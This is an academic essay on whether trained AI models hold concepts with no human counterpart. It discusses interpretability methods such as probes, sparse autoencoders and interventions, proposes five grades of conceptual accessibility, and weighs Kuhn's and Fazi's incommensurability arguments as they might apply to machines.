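# Incommensurable machine concepts and the limits of human assessment

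## What machine concepts are, and what having no human counterpart would mean

A machine concept is a distinction that a trained AI system represents internally and uses in computing its outputs. Many such distinctions match ones that people already draw. For example, a system that classifies tumour scans has to separate malignant tumours from benign ones. It is an open question whether all machine concepts have such a match. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever 2024) describes how one might not. Average lifespans in a community are falling for unknown reasons, so people give a data-mining system all the data they have, from medical records and court rulings to weather and GPS traffic data. The system finds a factor behind the decline and identifies some instances of it: certain hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds, and a recent spell of high pressure.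 The factor may be an undetected disease, in which case medicine needs little more than a new name for it. But it may cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that no predicate of any human language, simple or compound, applies to exactly the cases it covers. What would people then lack, and how could they tell?

The story is invented, and Cappelen and Dever offer it as a possibility, not as evidence. It is also a fairly mild case, because the system's job is to sort things, so people know at least that the unknown item is a category. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a map-making system that is free to redesign its own methods. It gradually adopts strange geometries and symbols that have no individual meaning, until it is unclear whether its output sorts anything at all. That case is at the outer edge of the subject, since the methods researchers have for looking inside models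 are methods for finding distinctions.

### Activations, features and how researchers test them

A language model does not keep its concepts as definitions. It cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes for each token a long list of numbers, its activations, which every layer of the network revises. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer in two steps (leaving out some rescaling):

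*h*′ = *h* + Attn(*h*), and then *h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

Here *h* stands for the lists as they arrive from the layer below. Attn, the attention step, brings in information from other tokens, and MLP then transforms each token's list separately. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the model computes its prediction of the next token from the final total. Every distinction the model makes depends on differences in these numbers.

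Some neurons, the individual numbers in a model's activations, stand for one thing, but many respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model encodes concepts as directions in the space of activations. These directions are nearly at right angles to one another, which lets the model represent more concepts than it has neurons.

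Suppose an activation is a list of three numbers, one for each neuron, and the direction of interest is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results measures how far the activation lies along the direction. The activation (3, 4, 1) scores 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so the direction is strongly present. The activation (4, −3, 1) scores 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, although its first number is larger. Ranking the two activations by the first neuron alone would therefore put them in the wrong order.

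A feature is a direction or pattern of this kind that researchers treat as carrying a machine concept. Barez and colleagues use the word more narrowly. They define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description, but they reserve "feature" for representations of concepts that humans can interpret. Their usage rules out by definition any feature that carries a concept people lack, while the wider usage leaves open whether such features exist.

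Researchers find features in two main ways. One is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations. For example, researchers collect sentences with and without praise, record the model's activations on each, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the information. Because someone must label the sentences first, such a probe finds only distinctions that someone can already draw.

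The sparse autoencoder needs no such marking. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

The *d*s are directions, the *f*s measure how strongly each is present, and *b* is a constant. Training reduces the error and pushes most of the *f*s to zero, so only a handful of entries are active for any one token. Researchers then read the texts on which an entry is strongly active and try to identify what those texts have in common. This is the closest the field comes to recovering a model's own categories. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the method assumes that features are rarely active and lie along straight lines. It may split a concept that the model encodes in some other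 shape across several entries, or miss it entirely.

Neither method shows that the model uses what it encodes. To test that, researchers intervene by deliberately changing the model's activity and observing how its behaviour changes. They can delete a direction, strengthen it, or copy in activity from another run. The standard example is a direction associated with refusing requests, which Arditi and colleagues found in 2024. Removing it made models refuse much less, and adding it made them refuse more. Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may be only one of several ways a model represents refusal.

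Ayonrinde and Jaburi put these pieces together in three tests, which they take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activity represents a property Z if

1. it carries information about Z, enough for a probe to succeed;
2. the model uses that information, so that removing it makes performance worse on tasks that depend on Z;
3. it can misrepresent, so that copying the pattern into a case without Z makes the model more likely to treat the case as having Z.

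The tests work well for concepts such as refusal or praise. They work less well when nobody can say what Z is, because the only available examples of Z are then the inputs on which the feature fires, and a probe that agrees with the feature on those inputs proves nothing. Researchers can still remove an unexplained pattern and measure the damage, so the evidence that something is a machine concept at all has to come mostly from interventions like this.

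### Designation and labelling

Designating a machine concept means picking it out by coordinates, by examples or by a procedure that finds it. Labelling it means stating in human words what it represents. "Feature 4,127 in layer 20" designates a concept exactly but doesn't label it. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) base their whole proposal in *Xeno-Interpretability* on this difference. In their terms, researchers use designation to identify which internal representation they are studying, and interpretation (labelling) to state what distinction it encodes.

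Philosophers of mind have long made a similar distinction between the vehicle of a representation, which is the part of the system that represents something, and its content, which is what it represents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction in the activations and sometimes the Golden Gate Bridge. This ambiguity makes it easy to assume that finding a feature means knowing what it represents.

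A label can be wrong, or only roughly right, even when we know exactly which part of a model it refers to. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single activation that tracked reasonably well whether a text was positive or negative. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) say the label doesn't seem bad at first glance. But they suggest writing it *sentiment*ₘ, with an M for machine, as a reminder that what the neuron tracks probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has mapped.

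A machine concept can have an English designation and still have no human counterpart. The short phrase "whatever makes feature 4,127 fire" applies to exactly the right cases, but it doesn't count as a human concept built from familiar parts. A person who has only that phrase can't sort a new case without running the model.

A human counterpart is a concept that people have, or can build from those they have, and that draws the same distinction well enough for the purpose at hand. There is therefore no fact about whether the sentiment neuron has a counterpart until someone says what the counterpart is for. Ordinary "positive sentiment" may be a fine counterpart for counting favourable film reviews but may be useless for predicting what the network does with sarcasm.

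### Human concepts, machine concepts and the remainder

Writers on the subject usually draw two overlapping circles, one for the concepts humans have (H) and one for the concepts a machine has (M). The overlap contains shared concepts, H minus M contains human concepts that machines lack, and M minus H contains machine concepts that humans lack. Hewitt and colleagues take their version from a diagram that Been Kim published in 2022. Their candidate for M minus H is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that it reflects a general pattern nobody has yet understood. This is a guess, since a surprising move could equally come from searching further ahead with familiar ideas.

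They are also suspicious of the overlap, because they expect the human and machine versions of any seemingly shared concept to differ on close inspection. By that standard, nearly every machine concept lacks a human counterpart, and the claim is no longer interesting. Nearly every concept that two people seem to share would fail the same test. M minus H could be large, small or empty only if the concepts are compared for a particular purpose.

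Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw the same overlapping circles and mark off a smaller area inside M minus H for alien concepts, which are machine concepts, if any exist, that are effectively untranslatable into human terms. The rest of M minus H is merely unfamiliar, and a person could come to understand it with effort or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that few or no alien concepts matter to how models behave. They call this conjecture the principle of explanatory optimism and leave it for others to prove.

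Pierucci and colleagues set things up differently. Their M contains every distinction that a particular model represents and uses. Their H is not the stock of human concepts at all: it is the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them. So H is a subset of M by definition, and what is left over,

X = M \ H,

contains what they call xeno-representations. The definition is tidy, and it puts the question in terms of one particular model, which suits experimental work. It has a cost, though. Human concepts that the model lacks drop out of the picture, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, and with them goes half of any mismatch. Two vocabularies can each contain terms for which the other has nothing, and that is hard to see on a diagram in which one circle swallows the other. The diagram also makes human understanding look like a small island in a large machine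 sea. Nobody has measured either area. (Pierucci and colleagues do prove that possible distinctions outnumber finite descriptions, but they say themselves that this leaves open which distinctions a trained model actually uses.)

The three versions lead to different classifications of the chess concepts found in AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. In a 2023 study that Hewitt and colleagues describe, Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were new to chess and taught them to four leading grandmasters. For Hewitt and colleagues, such a concept begins in M minus H and moves into the overlap as the grandmasters learn it. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, it was never alien. It is less clear how Pierucci and colleagues should classify it. They introduce their subject as something stronger than ideas that humans can grasp once somebody presents them, which would exclude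 the chess concepts. But their formal definition requires only that no adequate counterpart be available, and this was true of the chess concepts before the grandmasters learned them.

The case also raises the question of whose concepts belong in H. Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters, not beginners, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that the best explanation for someone depends on the concepts that person starts with. Most people lack most of the concepts of cardiology or contract law, so if H contained only the average person's concepts, M minus H would be very large just because it included specialist knowledge that other people have. It makes more sense to pool human concepts and ask whether anyone has a given concept or could build it.

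### Five grades

The cases that writers describe as having "no human counterpart" differ a good deal in how far out of reach they are. Circles can only show whether a concept is in or out, so it helps to separate five grades.

- (a) Unnamed but briefly definable. People have no word for the concept, but a sentence or two would do.
- (b) Definable only at impractical length. A definition in human terms exists, but nobody could hold it in mind or work with it.
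- (c) Learnable from examples though not definable. People who see enough cases begin to sort new ones correctly, without being able to say how.
- (d) Usable only by deference. People can use a word for the concept in their own sentences, but the word means what the machine means by it, and they rely on the machine to say what it applies to.
- (e) Open to designation alone. People can locate the concept, detect it and intervene on it, and nothing more.

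A concept in grade (a) gains a human counterpart once somebody writes the sentence that expresses it, and one in grade (c) gains a counterpart once people learn it. Only concepts in grades (d) and (e) stay outside human thought however hard people work at them.

A concept's strangeness is a poor guide to its grade. The philosopher Nelson Goodman coined the word "grue" in the mid-twentieth century, and philosophers have treated it as a model of a bizarre concept ever since. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen date, say 1 January 2040, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the first claim implies that emeralds first examined in 2040 will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue. Goodman asked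 why people are right to project "green" into the future and not "grue".

The problem is hard, but grue is easy to state. Its definition takes two colour words and a date, so it falls in grade (a). A concept this easy to state can still be unnatural and dangerous. A model that had learned grue in place of green would behave normally until 2040 and then go badly wrong, and an engineer who found the fault could explain it to anyone in a minute.

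The same goes for the "Echoid", a feature that Pierucci and colleagues imagine. It makes distant words in a text more likely to share some aspect of their spelling; elsewhere they describe an intervention that makes the first and fifteenth words more likely to both contain the letter *a*. Nobody would have thought to look for such a feature, but Pierucci and colleagues concede that human terms describe it completely. It is odd, then, that the Echoid heads their list of illustrative xeno-representations. By their own account, combining familiar ideas into something new, such as a mermaid or a centaur, does not take a concept outside human reach, and the Echoid is a combination of letters and word positions.

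Hewitt and colleagues' argument is mostly about grade (b). They grant that it may be possible to describe any machine concept in natural language, but they see a practical problem in needing a "potentially long and cumbersome" description. If we had no word for a house and had to spell out the meaning every time, we would never come up with "houseboat". They therefore propose coining new words for machine concepts. Their human examples are the Dutch *gezelligheid* and the Korean *jeong*, and they gloss both in brackets in under twenty words. The glosses lose something, as they say of *jeong*, but the examples suggest that many supposedly untranslatable concepts belong in (a) or not far into (b).

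A definition counts for grade (b) only if it is stated in terms of what the concept is about, such as patients, weather or chess positions, and not in terms of the multiplications that detect it. Without this limit, grade (b) would include everything in the grades below it, because a neural network is a program, and the arithmetic that produces any feature is already a complete, though extremely long, definition of that feature. Hewitt and colleagues note that researchers have this program and that nobody regards it as understanding.

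People learn most of their own concepts in the manner of grade (c), as a child learns "dog" from dogs. Cappelen and Dever think that people might acquire the lifespan factor this way, but that the examples might never be enough to show which rule the system is following. Grue illustrates the problem, since no number of emeralds examined before 2040 would tell a learner whether the teacher meant "green" or "grue". The grandmasters are the best case so far of people succeeding, and Hewitt and colleagues call AlphaZero's concepts "alien, but learnable". In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical tutor of this kind that could talk. It would work out what a player already knows, set puzzles just beyond that, and lead up to a concept they call "super_chess_37". Learning a concept from examples does not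 prove that it can't be defined, since somebody might write a definition later.

Deference, in grade (d), may be harder than it looks. Cappelen and Dever take a made-up word, "gloobish", and distinguish two things people could do with it. People could stipulate that it is short for "has whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes". This always works but achieves very little, because the word then describes the machine's behaviour, and people could do as much by pointing. This use is designation and belongs in (e). Or people could try to use "gloobish" to mean the very property the system is tracking. Their reliance on the system would fix the word's meaning without being part of it, and they would then have the concept in their language at second hand. Cappelen and Dever are unsure that this can succeed, since deferring to someone seems to involve thinking that they know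 more about the subject, and an AI system may not know anything. If it cannot succeed, grade (d) is empty and the concepts placed there belong in (e).

The story leaves open which grade the lifespan factor belongs in. If epidemiologists studied a few hundred instances and began to spot new ones unaided, the factor would be in (c). If only the system could ever flag them, it would be in (d) or (e). A doctor might still find a sentence that expresses it, which would put it in (a). A concept's grade depends on what people have tried, so placing a concept in (e) means only that attempts have failed so far, unless there is an argument that every attempt must fail.

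### Opacity, noise and mixtures

Most of what people do not understand about AI models is due to ordinary opacity rather than missing concepts. Researchers can read every number in a network and still not know how it arrives at an answer. For example, the refusal direction went unnoticed until someone looked for it, but describing it required no new word. People already understood the distinction and just didn't know where the model represented it. Better instruments remove ordinary opacity, but they would not help with a concept that has no human counterpart. Even with a perfect view of the feature and every example of it, people would still not see what the examples had in common.

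The other reasons people call AI systems alien don't imply that a machine concept lacks a human counterpart either. Pierucci and colleagues list three: a system may be far more capable than humans, may have goals that diverge from theirs, and may propose scientific ideas that no human community was likely to think of. People can describe the abilities and the goals in ordinary terms, and they can follow the ideas once someone puts them forward.

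Noise can look like a machine concept with no human counterpart, because anyone can draw a line through a model's activations and call one side a category. If some part of a network could be in only twenty different states, there would be 2²⁰ ways, over a million, to pick out a group of them. Almost none of those groups would mean anything to people, and almost none would affect what the network does, so they would not be machine concepts. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of a model's representations of the second Goldberg variation and the Byzantine emperor Alexios I Komnenos. Both are lists of numbers, so there is a list exactly halfway between them, though people have no idea of what lies halfway between the music and the man. That midpoint is interesting only if the model does something systematic there.

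To address this, researchers change the candidate pattern, change a random direction by the same amount as a control, and check whether the candidate has effects that the random change does not. This test matters even when a feature seems to make sense. Menon and colleagues, cited by Pierucci and colleagues, found entries in sparse autoencoders that matched interpretable properties of the input but had little influence on what the model computed.

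Mixtures of familiar concepts are the hardest to rule out. Polysemantic neurons fire on unrelated kinds of input. Suppose one fires on Korean text and on legal citations. A researcher reading the examples would find no single concept that covers them and might conclude that the neuron represents a concept humans lack. More likely, two familiar concepts share the neuron. A sparse autoencoder may separate them into two features, each with an obvious label.

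Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a concept that has no exact human counterpart. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise in a dialogue, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule reads, a late branch that changes a program's result, and a picture whose apparent subject turns out to be background. A hurried researcher would dismiss these examples as unrelated or label the feature "expectation violation". But the model might be using a single distinction that the phrase only roughly describes. Researchers can't tell from a list of examples alone whether a feature represents one concept that cuts across human categories or several human concepts.

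Swapping the feature's activity between examples offers some help. Researchers can replace the activity it contributes on a legal example with the activity it contributes on a musical one, then see how the rest of the network responds. If everything downstream carries on much as before, the network treats the two as one kind of thing. If the output goes wrong in ways that have to do with music, the network distinguishes between them.

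Even then, the verdict depends on how finely the researcher divides the model's activity. Sparse autoencoders show an effect called feature splitting, in which the same activity yields fewer, broader features or more, narrower ones, depending on the experimenter's choices. Williams and colleagues report that the field has no principled way to choose between such decompositions, and they doubt that there is a single true one. Different decompositions may serve different purposes. If they are right, nobody can count the members of M, and a feature with no human counterpart in one decomposition might break up into familiar features in another. Anyone who claims to have found a concept that people lack should say which decomposition it came from and whether it also appeared in the others.

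## Kuhn's incommensurability and whether it applies to machines

Two vocabularies are incommensurable when their categories cut across each other, so that some terms in one have no exact translation in the other. Philosophers of science have argued about such vocabularies since the 1960s. The word comes from Greek geometry, where two lengths are incommensurable if no unit fits a whole number of times into both. For example, a square with sides one unit long has a diagonal of √2 units, and these lengths have no common measure, although the diagonal is visibly longer.

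### The claims of 1962

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, arrived at the idea of incommensurability in the 1940s while reading Aristotle, whose physics seemed to him full of nonsense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, the nonsense disappeared once he stopped reading Aristotle's "motion" as change of place. Aristotle's word also covered growth, decay and changes of quality, so a falling stone was only one example of a much broader kind of change.

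In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn called the traditions before and after a scientific revolution incommensurable in several senses. Scientists on the two sides disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. They use some of the same words to mean and refer to different things. They also see different things. A Newtonian sees a pendulum where an Aristotelian saw a weight that something was keeping from falling freely. Kuhn even wrote that the two groups work in different worlds.

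The philosopher Paul Feyerabend used the word in print the same year. For him, two theories are incommensurable if nobody can define the main concepts of one in the basic descriptive terms of the other, or connect them by any correct empirical statement. He limited this to theories that apply to everything in the universe and that people take as descriptions of reality. His best-known example was Newton's and Einstein's mechanics, which both use the terms "mass", "length" and "time" but with different meanings.

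In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) wrote that he had used the term "incommensurability" more broadly than Feyerabend, while Feyerabend had made more sweeping claims for it. They agreed that when terms change meaning between two theories, nobody can define all the terms of one in the vocabulary of the other. This claim about concepts is the part of incommensurability that might apply to trained models, and Kuhn spent the rest of his life refining it.

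### Kinds that may not overlap

The later version is much narrower. In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) applies it only to kind terms, roughly the nouns for sorts of thing, such as "dog", "gold" and "planet". Kind terms obey what he calls the no-overlap principle: two kinds may share members only if one contains the other. Dogs and mammals can overlap because every dog is a mammal, but no dog can also be a cat. If people met an animal that was both a dog and a cat, they would have to redraw part of the classification, not just add a new word. Kuhn's more realistic example is the duck-billed platypus.

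The reason for the principle is that people attach expectations to kind terms. People who know that an animal is a dog can predict much of what it will do, and if it were also a cat, they would have conflicting predictions about the same animal.

The principle is false as a claim about all nouns. Many dogs are pets, for example, but not all are, and some pets are goldfish. The principle is more plausible for terms that people learn together as alternatives, such as "solid", "liquid" and "gas". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn came to think most kind terms are like this.

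On Kuhn's account, translation fails where a kind in one vocabulary overlaps a kind in the other and neither contains the other. The failure is local, because most of the two vocabularies still match. Kuhn borrows an example from the linguist John Lyons. French divides floor coverings into *tapis*, *paillasson*, *carpette* and others, and none of these words applies to exactly the things English speakers call mats. Whenever a cat is sitting on a mat, some French sentence describes the scene correctly, but no single French sentence is true in exactly the situations where "the cat sat on the mat" is true.

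### The word "planet"

Kuhn's best example comes from astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, which put the Earth at the centre, there were seven planets. In the system of Copernicus, which put the Sun there, astronomers of the time counted six:

Ptolemaic planets = {Moon, Mercury, Venus, Sun, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn}

Copernican planets = {Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn}

The Ptolemaic and Copernican lists of planets share five members. Only the Ptolemaic list includes the Sun and the Moon, and only the Copernican list includes the Earth, so neither kind contains the other. If a Copernican tried to keep both kinds in one vocabulary, Mars would belong to one kind whose members circle the Earth and another whose members circle the Sun.

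It may seem that a translator could get round this with a list. Wherever a Ptolemaic text has "planet", the translator writes "the Sun, the Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter or Saturn". This translates the term's extension, which is the set of things it applies to, but it leaves out the rule for new cases. Suppose an astronomer finds a small body circling Jupiter, as Galileo did in 1610. The list is no help, because the body isn't on it. Someone who counts as planets the bodies that wander against the fixed stars will be inclined to include it. Someone who counts the bodies that circle the Sun will put it with the Moon. (Usage took a while to settle, and Galileo himself called Jupiter's moons planets.)

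Kuhn concludes that nobody can express the content of "planets travel around the sun" in a statement that uses the Ptolemaic categories. If this means that no explanation would do, the claim is stronger than the example supports. "Heavenly body that wanders against the fixed stars" is a rough English statement of the older rule. The phrase leaves out everything else a Ptolemaic astronomer expected of planets and how that category related to others, and a reader who wants this has to learn some Ptolemaic astronomy. But people used the old concept for more than a thousand years, so a concept can be incommensurable with one human vocabulary and still be one that humans can grasp.

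### The bilingual

In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn accepts that a speaker of one language can, with enough imagination and effort, understand anything that can be said in another. He denies only that this understanding requires translation. He uses "translation" to mean an almost mechanical process in which a manual gives, for each string of words in one language, a string in the other that can replace it without changing the truth of what is said. The philosopher W. V. Quine had argued that many rival manuals would fit the evidence equally well, and Kuhn replied that often none does. People who cannot translate a vocabulary can still learn it, as a child or an immigrant learns a language, and so become bilingual.

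According to Kuhn, definitions play almost no part in how students of Newtonian physics learn the word "force". A teacher shows them situations with and without a force and uses the word in sentences about them, some of which are laws of nature. The students have to regroup motions they thought they understood. Children and Aristotelians think a force acts on a thrown stone but not on a falling stone or a spinning top. For a Newtonian, all three involve forces, and the only motion without a force is motion in a straight line at constant speed, which nobody can show directly in a classroom. Kuhn remembered a lecturer sliding a block of ice across a sheet of glass to teach him the idea.

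Students can also reach the same concepts by different routes. One learns "mass" from Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and then learns the law of gravity as a discovery about the world. Another learns "mass" from the law of gravity and then learns the second law as the discovery. They will apply the word to the same things and talk to each other without trouble. Kuhn compares them to people whose maps of the United States have different grids, who give different coordinates for Chicago but find the same city. The difference shows only if an observation contradicts the theory, when each student will be more willing to give up the law they learned as a discovery.

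Bilinguals must always remember which vocabulary they are using, because the same sentence can be true in one and false or meaningless in the other. They can add the old terms to their own language only if they reserve those terms for special use, as philosophers do with "grue".

Incommensurable theories can still be compared, and Kuhn complained for decades about readers who took "incommensurable" to mean "incomparable". The side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure, but the diagonal is longer, and we can calculate their ratio to any number of decimal places. Rival theories likewise share most of their vocabulary, and scientists can ask which is more accurate, simpler, or wider in scope. Kuhn insisted that these standards don't determine the choice, since scientists may weigh them differently.

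### The reference objection

Most of Kuhn's critics have drawn on the theory of reference, the study of how words come to stand for things. According to the causal theory, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, people name a kind by pointing to samples and saying in effect "this, and whatever is the same stuff". Later speakers use the word for that stuff even if their beliefs about it are wrong. An ancient goldsmith and a modern chemist therefore refer to the same metal when they talk about gold, although only the chemist knows that its atomic number is 79. If reference stays fixed when theories change, two theories can contradict each other about the same things, and it hardly matters if their definitions can't be translated.

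Philip Kitcher applied this to eighteenth-century chemistry, Kuhn's own favourite period. Chemists then explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that was supposed to leave a body as it burned. No such substance exists, but when Joseph Priestley breathed the gas he called "dephlogisticated air" and reported that he felt well on it, Kitcher thinks he was referring to oxygen, and that modern readers can say so. Kuhn agreed that a historian can often identify what Priestley was talking about. But he replied in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that Kitcher treats keeping the reference as the only thing a translation has to do. Replacing "dephlogisticated air" with "oxygen" keeps Priestley's observation and makes it true, but it loses the connection with phlogiston, so a reader can no longer see why Priestley thought this air was related to the others he wrote about.

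The causal theory also works less well for some words than for "gold". Kuhn disputes Putnam's claim that "water" already referred to H₂O in 1750. Chemists at that time considered being liquid essential to water, and they classed ice and steam as different substances. They began to class substances in a way that let the same one be solid, liquid or gas only in the 1780s. "H₂O" therefore covers more than "water" did in 1750, because it includes ice and steam. Anyone who fixes this by adding "in liquid form" has to explain why being liquid is essential to water and other properties are not.

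Jacob McDowell argues in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference* (2025) that the objection rests on a misreading. Critics assume that Kuhn took the meaning of a scientific term to be a description, so that a new theory brings new descriptions and loses the old subject matter. The causal theory would be a good answer to that view. But Kuhn called the causal theory a great advance and used it himself. It lets a historian follow Mars, the Moon and the Earth as individual bodies through the Copernican revolution, but not the kind "planet", because the revolution changed how the bodies were grouped. McDowell stresses Kuhn's idea of redubbing, in which a community fixes the reference of its kind terms again with a different set of samples, usually for several terms at a time. Critics would then have to show, for each of Kuhn's cases, that no redubbing took place.

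This is a good defence of Kuhn's consistency, but it does less to show that incommensurability has serious consequences. Howard Sankey, in *Incommensurability*, already allows reference to change after the first naming and lets descriptions help fix it, yet he still holds that theories can be compared through the things they both refer to. The example of the planets largely supports him. Venus is on both lists, and when Galileo saw through his telescope that it goes through a full set of phases like the Moon's, this counted against Ptolemy's arrangement whatever anyone meant by "planet". Also, not every change of reference involves crossing kinds. Moti Mizrahi, in *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis*, points out that the one does not logically follow from the other, and he thinks the history of science contains evidence against Kuhn as well. This leaves the fairly modest claim that kinds sometimes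 cross, and that where they do, a reader has to learn the other kind and cannot look it up in a dictionary.

### Carrying the argument over to models

To apply this modest claim to trained models, one needs three premises:

1. Models have taxonomies in Kuhn's sense.
2. Some of the kinds in these taxonomies overlap human kinds, with neither containing the other.
3. Where this happens, no human term translates the machine concept.

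Kuhn's writings partly support the first premise. In *The Road Since Structure*, he says he might do better to speak of concepts than of words, and he thinks that animals have taxonomies too. In a note to *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he adds that it wouldn't matter if a skilled neurosurgeon had implanted a person's vocabulary, as long as the surgery also left the traces that learning from examples would have left. The odd way a model acquired its concepts therefore doesn't disqualify it.

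But a taxonomy needs kinds that are separate from one another. In a late manuscript that McDowell quotes, Kuhn describes a learner who comes to see the members of each kind as a cluster, with empty space between the clusters. The features that researchers extract from language models don't obviously separate this way. They vary in strength, and several are active at once. A word in a French contract might activate one feature for French and another for legal language. Neither feature contains the other, yet they don't conflict, because they are more like adjectives than kind terms. To show that a model has a taxonomy, researchers would have to find a group of classes where strengthening one weakens the others and the model predicts different things for the members of each. Many image classifiers have something like this in their final step, where the scores for all the classes must add up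 to 1, but people usually chose those classes.

The second premise has to be tested by experiment, but Kuhn's account rules out several things that could be mistaken for crossing, including differences in method and finer divisions. Two ornithologists who recognise ducks, one by the beak and the other by the tail, have the same concept of a duck for Kuhn's purposes. A model that recognises ducks by a statistical property of their outlines that no person could see would also have that concept, provided it picked out the same birds and separated them from the same neighbouring kinds. If a model distinguished forty kinds of comma, each would still be a kind of comma, so the no-overlap principle would be satisfied.

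Mistakes are harder to classify. Suppose a model groups most dogs with a few foxes. This class overlaps "dog" and "fox" without fully containing either, so it formally counts as crossing kinds. But it could also be the class of dogs with some errors in it. Researchers can intervene to look for evidence. If the model then makes predictions about the foxes that would suit dogs, and those predictions are poor, the grouping is most naturally read as an error. If the model treats the mixed class consistently and predicts well, the class may be a coherent concept that differs from ours.

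The third premise is the weakest. Concepts that cut across each other block translation only where both are kinds and bring conflicting expectations. The lifespan factor in Cappelen and Dever's story cuts across every ordinary classification, but so does "dangerous". People could add a word for the factor without changing how they classify things, as long as they used it for a property and not to replace categories such as diseases and weather. They might still be unable to say what the property is, but that is not the difficulty Kuhn described.

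If a machine concept were a rival kind, we would need to keep its vocabulary separate from ours, as bilinguals do with a second vocabulary. The subscript that Hewitt and colleagues use in *sentiment*ₘ does this fairly well, since it shows which vocabulary is in use and keeps readers from confusing the machine's word with the human one.

### Communities and shared history

For Kuhn, a taxonomy belongs primarily to a community. Its members need not have identical concepts, only concepts with the same structure, and they find out whether they do by talking to each other. When a child calls a fox a dog, for example, other speakers correct the child. A trained model has no community in this sense. Copies of the model don't provide one, because they share the same mistakes and have no reason to correct each other. Among people, correction shows whether an odd use of a word is an error or the local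 custom. Without it, the same question is harder to answer for a model.

The lack of a community makes a machine concept harder to interpret, but it doesn't prevent people from learning it. Historians learned Aristotle's physics from texts alone, with no Aristotelians to correct them and no way to ask Aristotle about new cases. Researchers can test a model on as many new cases as they like, and they can intervene on it. Their task is harder in another respect, because Aristotle wrote to be understood and a feature in the middle of a network has no such purpose.

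Shared history matters more. Kuhn thinks the vocabularies of two communities must overlap in major ways to provide "bridgeheads" from which members of one can learn the other's. Copernicus, for example, learned astronomy from Ptolemaic books. Humans also share a biology, which Kuhn thinks partly explains the structure of their concepts. A model has no such body and no ancestors, so it might seem to lack bridgeheads altogether.

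This is much too quick for language models. They are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of human classifications, and the easiest way to predict what people will write about dogs is presumably to have something close to the concept of a dog, even if the model learned it by reading rather than by living among people. The training also makes crossing kinds less likely, but it doesn't rule them out, because text contains regularities that its writers never noticed and that a model can use. AlphaZero is further from human concepts, since it learned chess by playing against itself. But it shares the board, the pieces and the rules with human players, and these gave the grandmasters a sufficient bridgehead.

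On Kuhn's account, then, we should expect at most a few scattered crossing kinds, which people could in principle learn. These would belong in grade (c), among the concepts that people can learn from examples but not define, or higher. Kuhn's belief that every vocabulary can be learned is an assumption about human communities, and he had no evidence about machines. Still, anyone who thinks that some machine concepts are permanently out of reach needs an argument that Kuhn doesn't provide.

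### Fazi's stronger claim

The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi argues for something stronger in *Beyond Human* (2020). She claims that human thought and what she calls algorithmic thought are incommensurable in how they abstract, meaning how they draw general concepts from particular cases. Her argument is roughly that two parties need some common experience to communicate an abstraction. Humans have bodies and lives, and computing machines have neither, so human and machine abstractions have no common ground and no shared standard by which anyone could measure one against the other.

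Fazi's main example is a network that learns to recognise handwritten zeros. A person might notice that a zero looks like an upright oval, while the network finds complicated patterns of lighter and darker pixels in grids of numbers. Fazi holds that a human could not have abstracted these patterns. Explainable AI research tries to make the decisions of AI systems intelligible to people, and much of it treats explanation as translation from machine terms into human ones. She suspects that researchers who look inside these systems may find nothing to translate, because humans could never have represented what is there.

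Fazi knows that this goes beyond Kuhn, and she calls for a "radical version" of the concept. It goes further in at least three ways. Kuhn's failures of translation are local, and he finds them by comparing particular kinds, whereas hers covers all human and machine abstraction and follows from what humans and machines are. Kuhn requires a large overlap in every case, and she says there is no common ground. And Kuhn's incommensurable concepts can be learned, which it is hard to see how hers could be. (She does note his distinction between interpreting and translating, and she allows that people can compare the two kinds of thinking in a partial way.)

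The zeros are a poor example for Fazi's purpose. The network learns from thousands of images that people have labeled as zeros, and if the training goes well, it sorts new images much as people do. By Kuhn's standard, it has learned the human kind using different features, like the ornithologist who looks at tails. The pixel patterns may be strange, and people may be unable to follow the calculation, but that is ordinary opacity. To show incommensurability, Fazi would need a network whose class of zeros systematically overlapped the human one and still helped the network perform its task.

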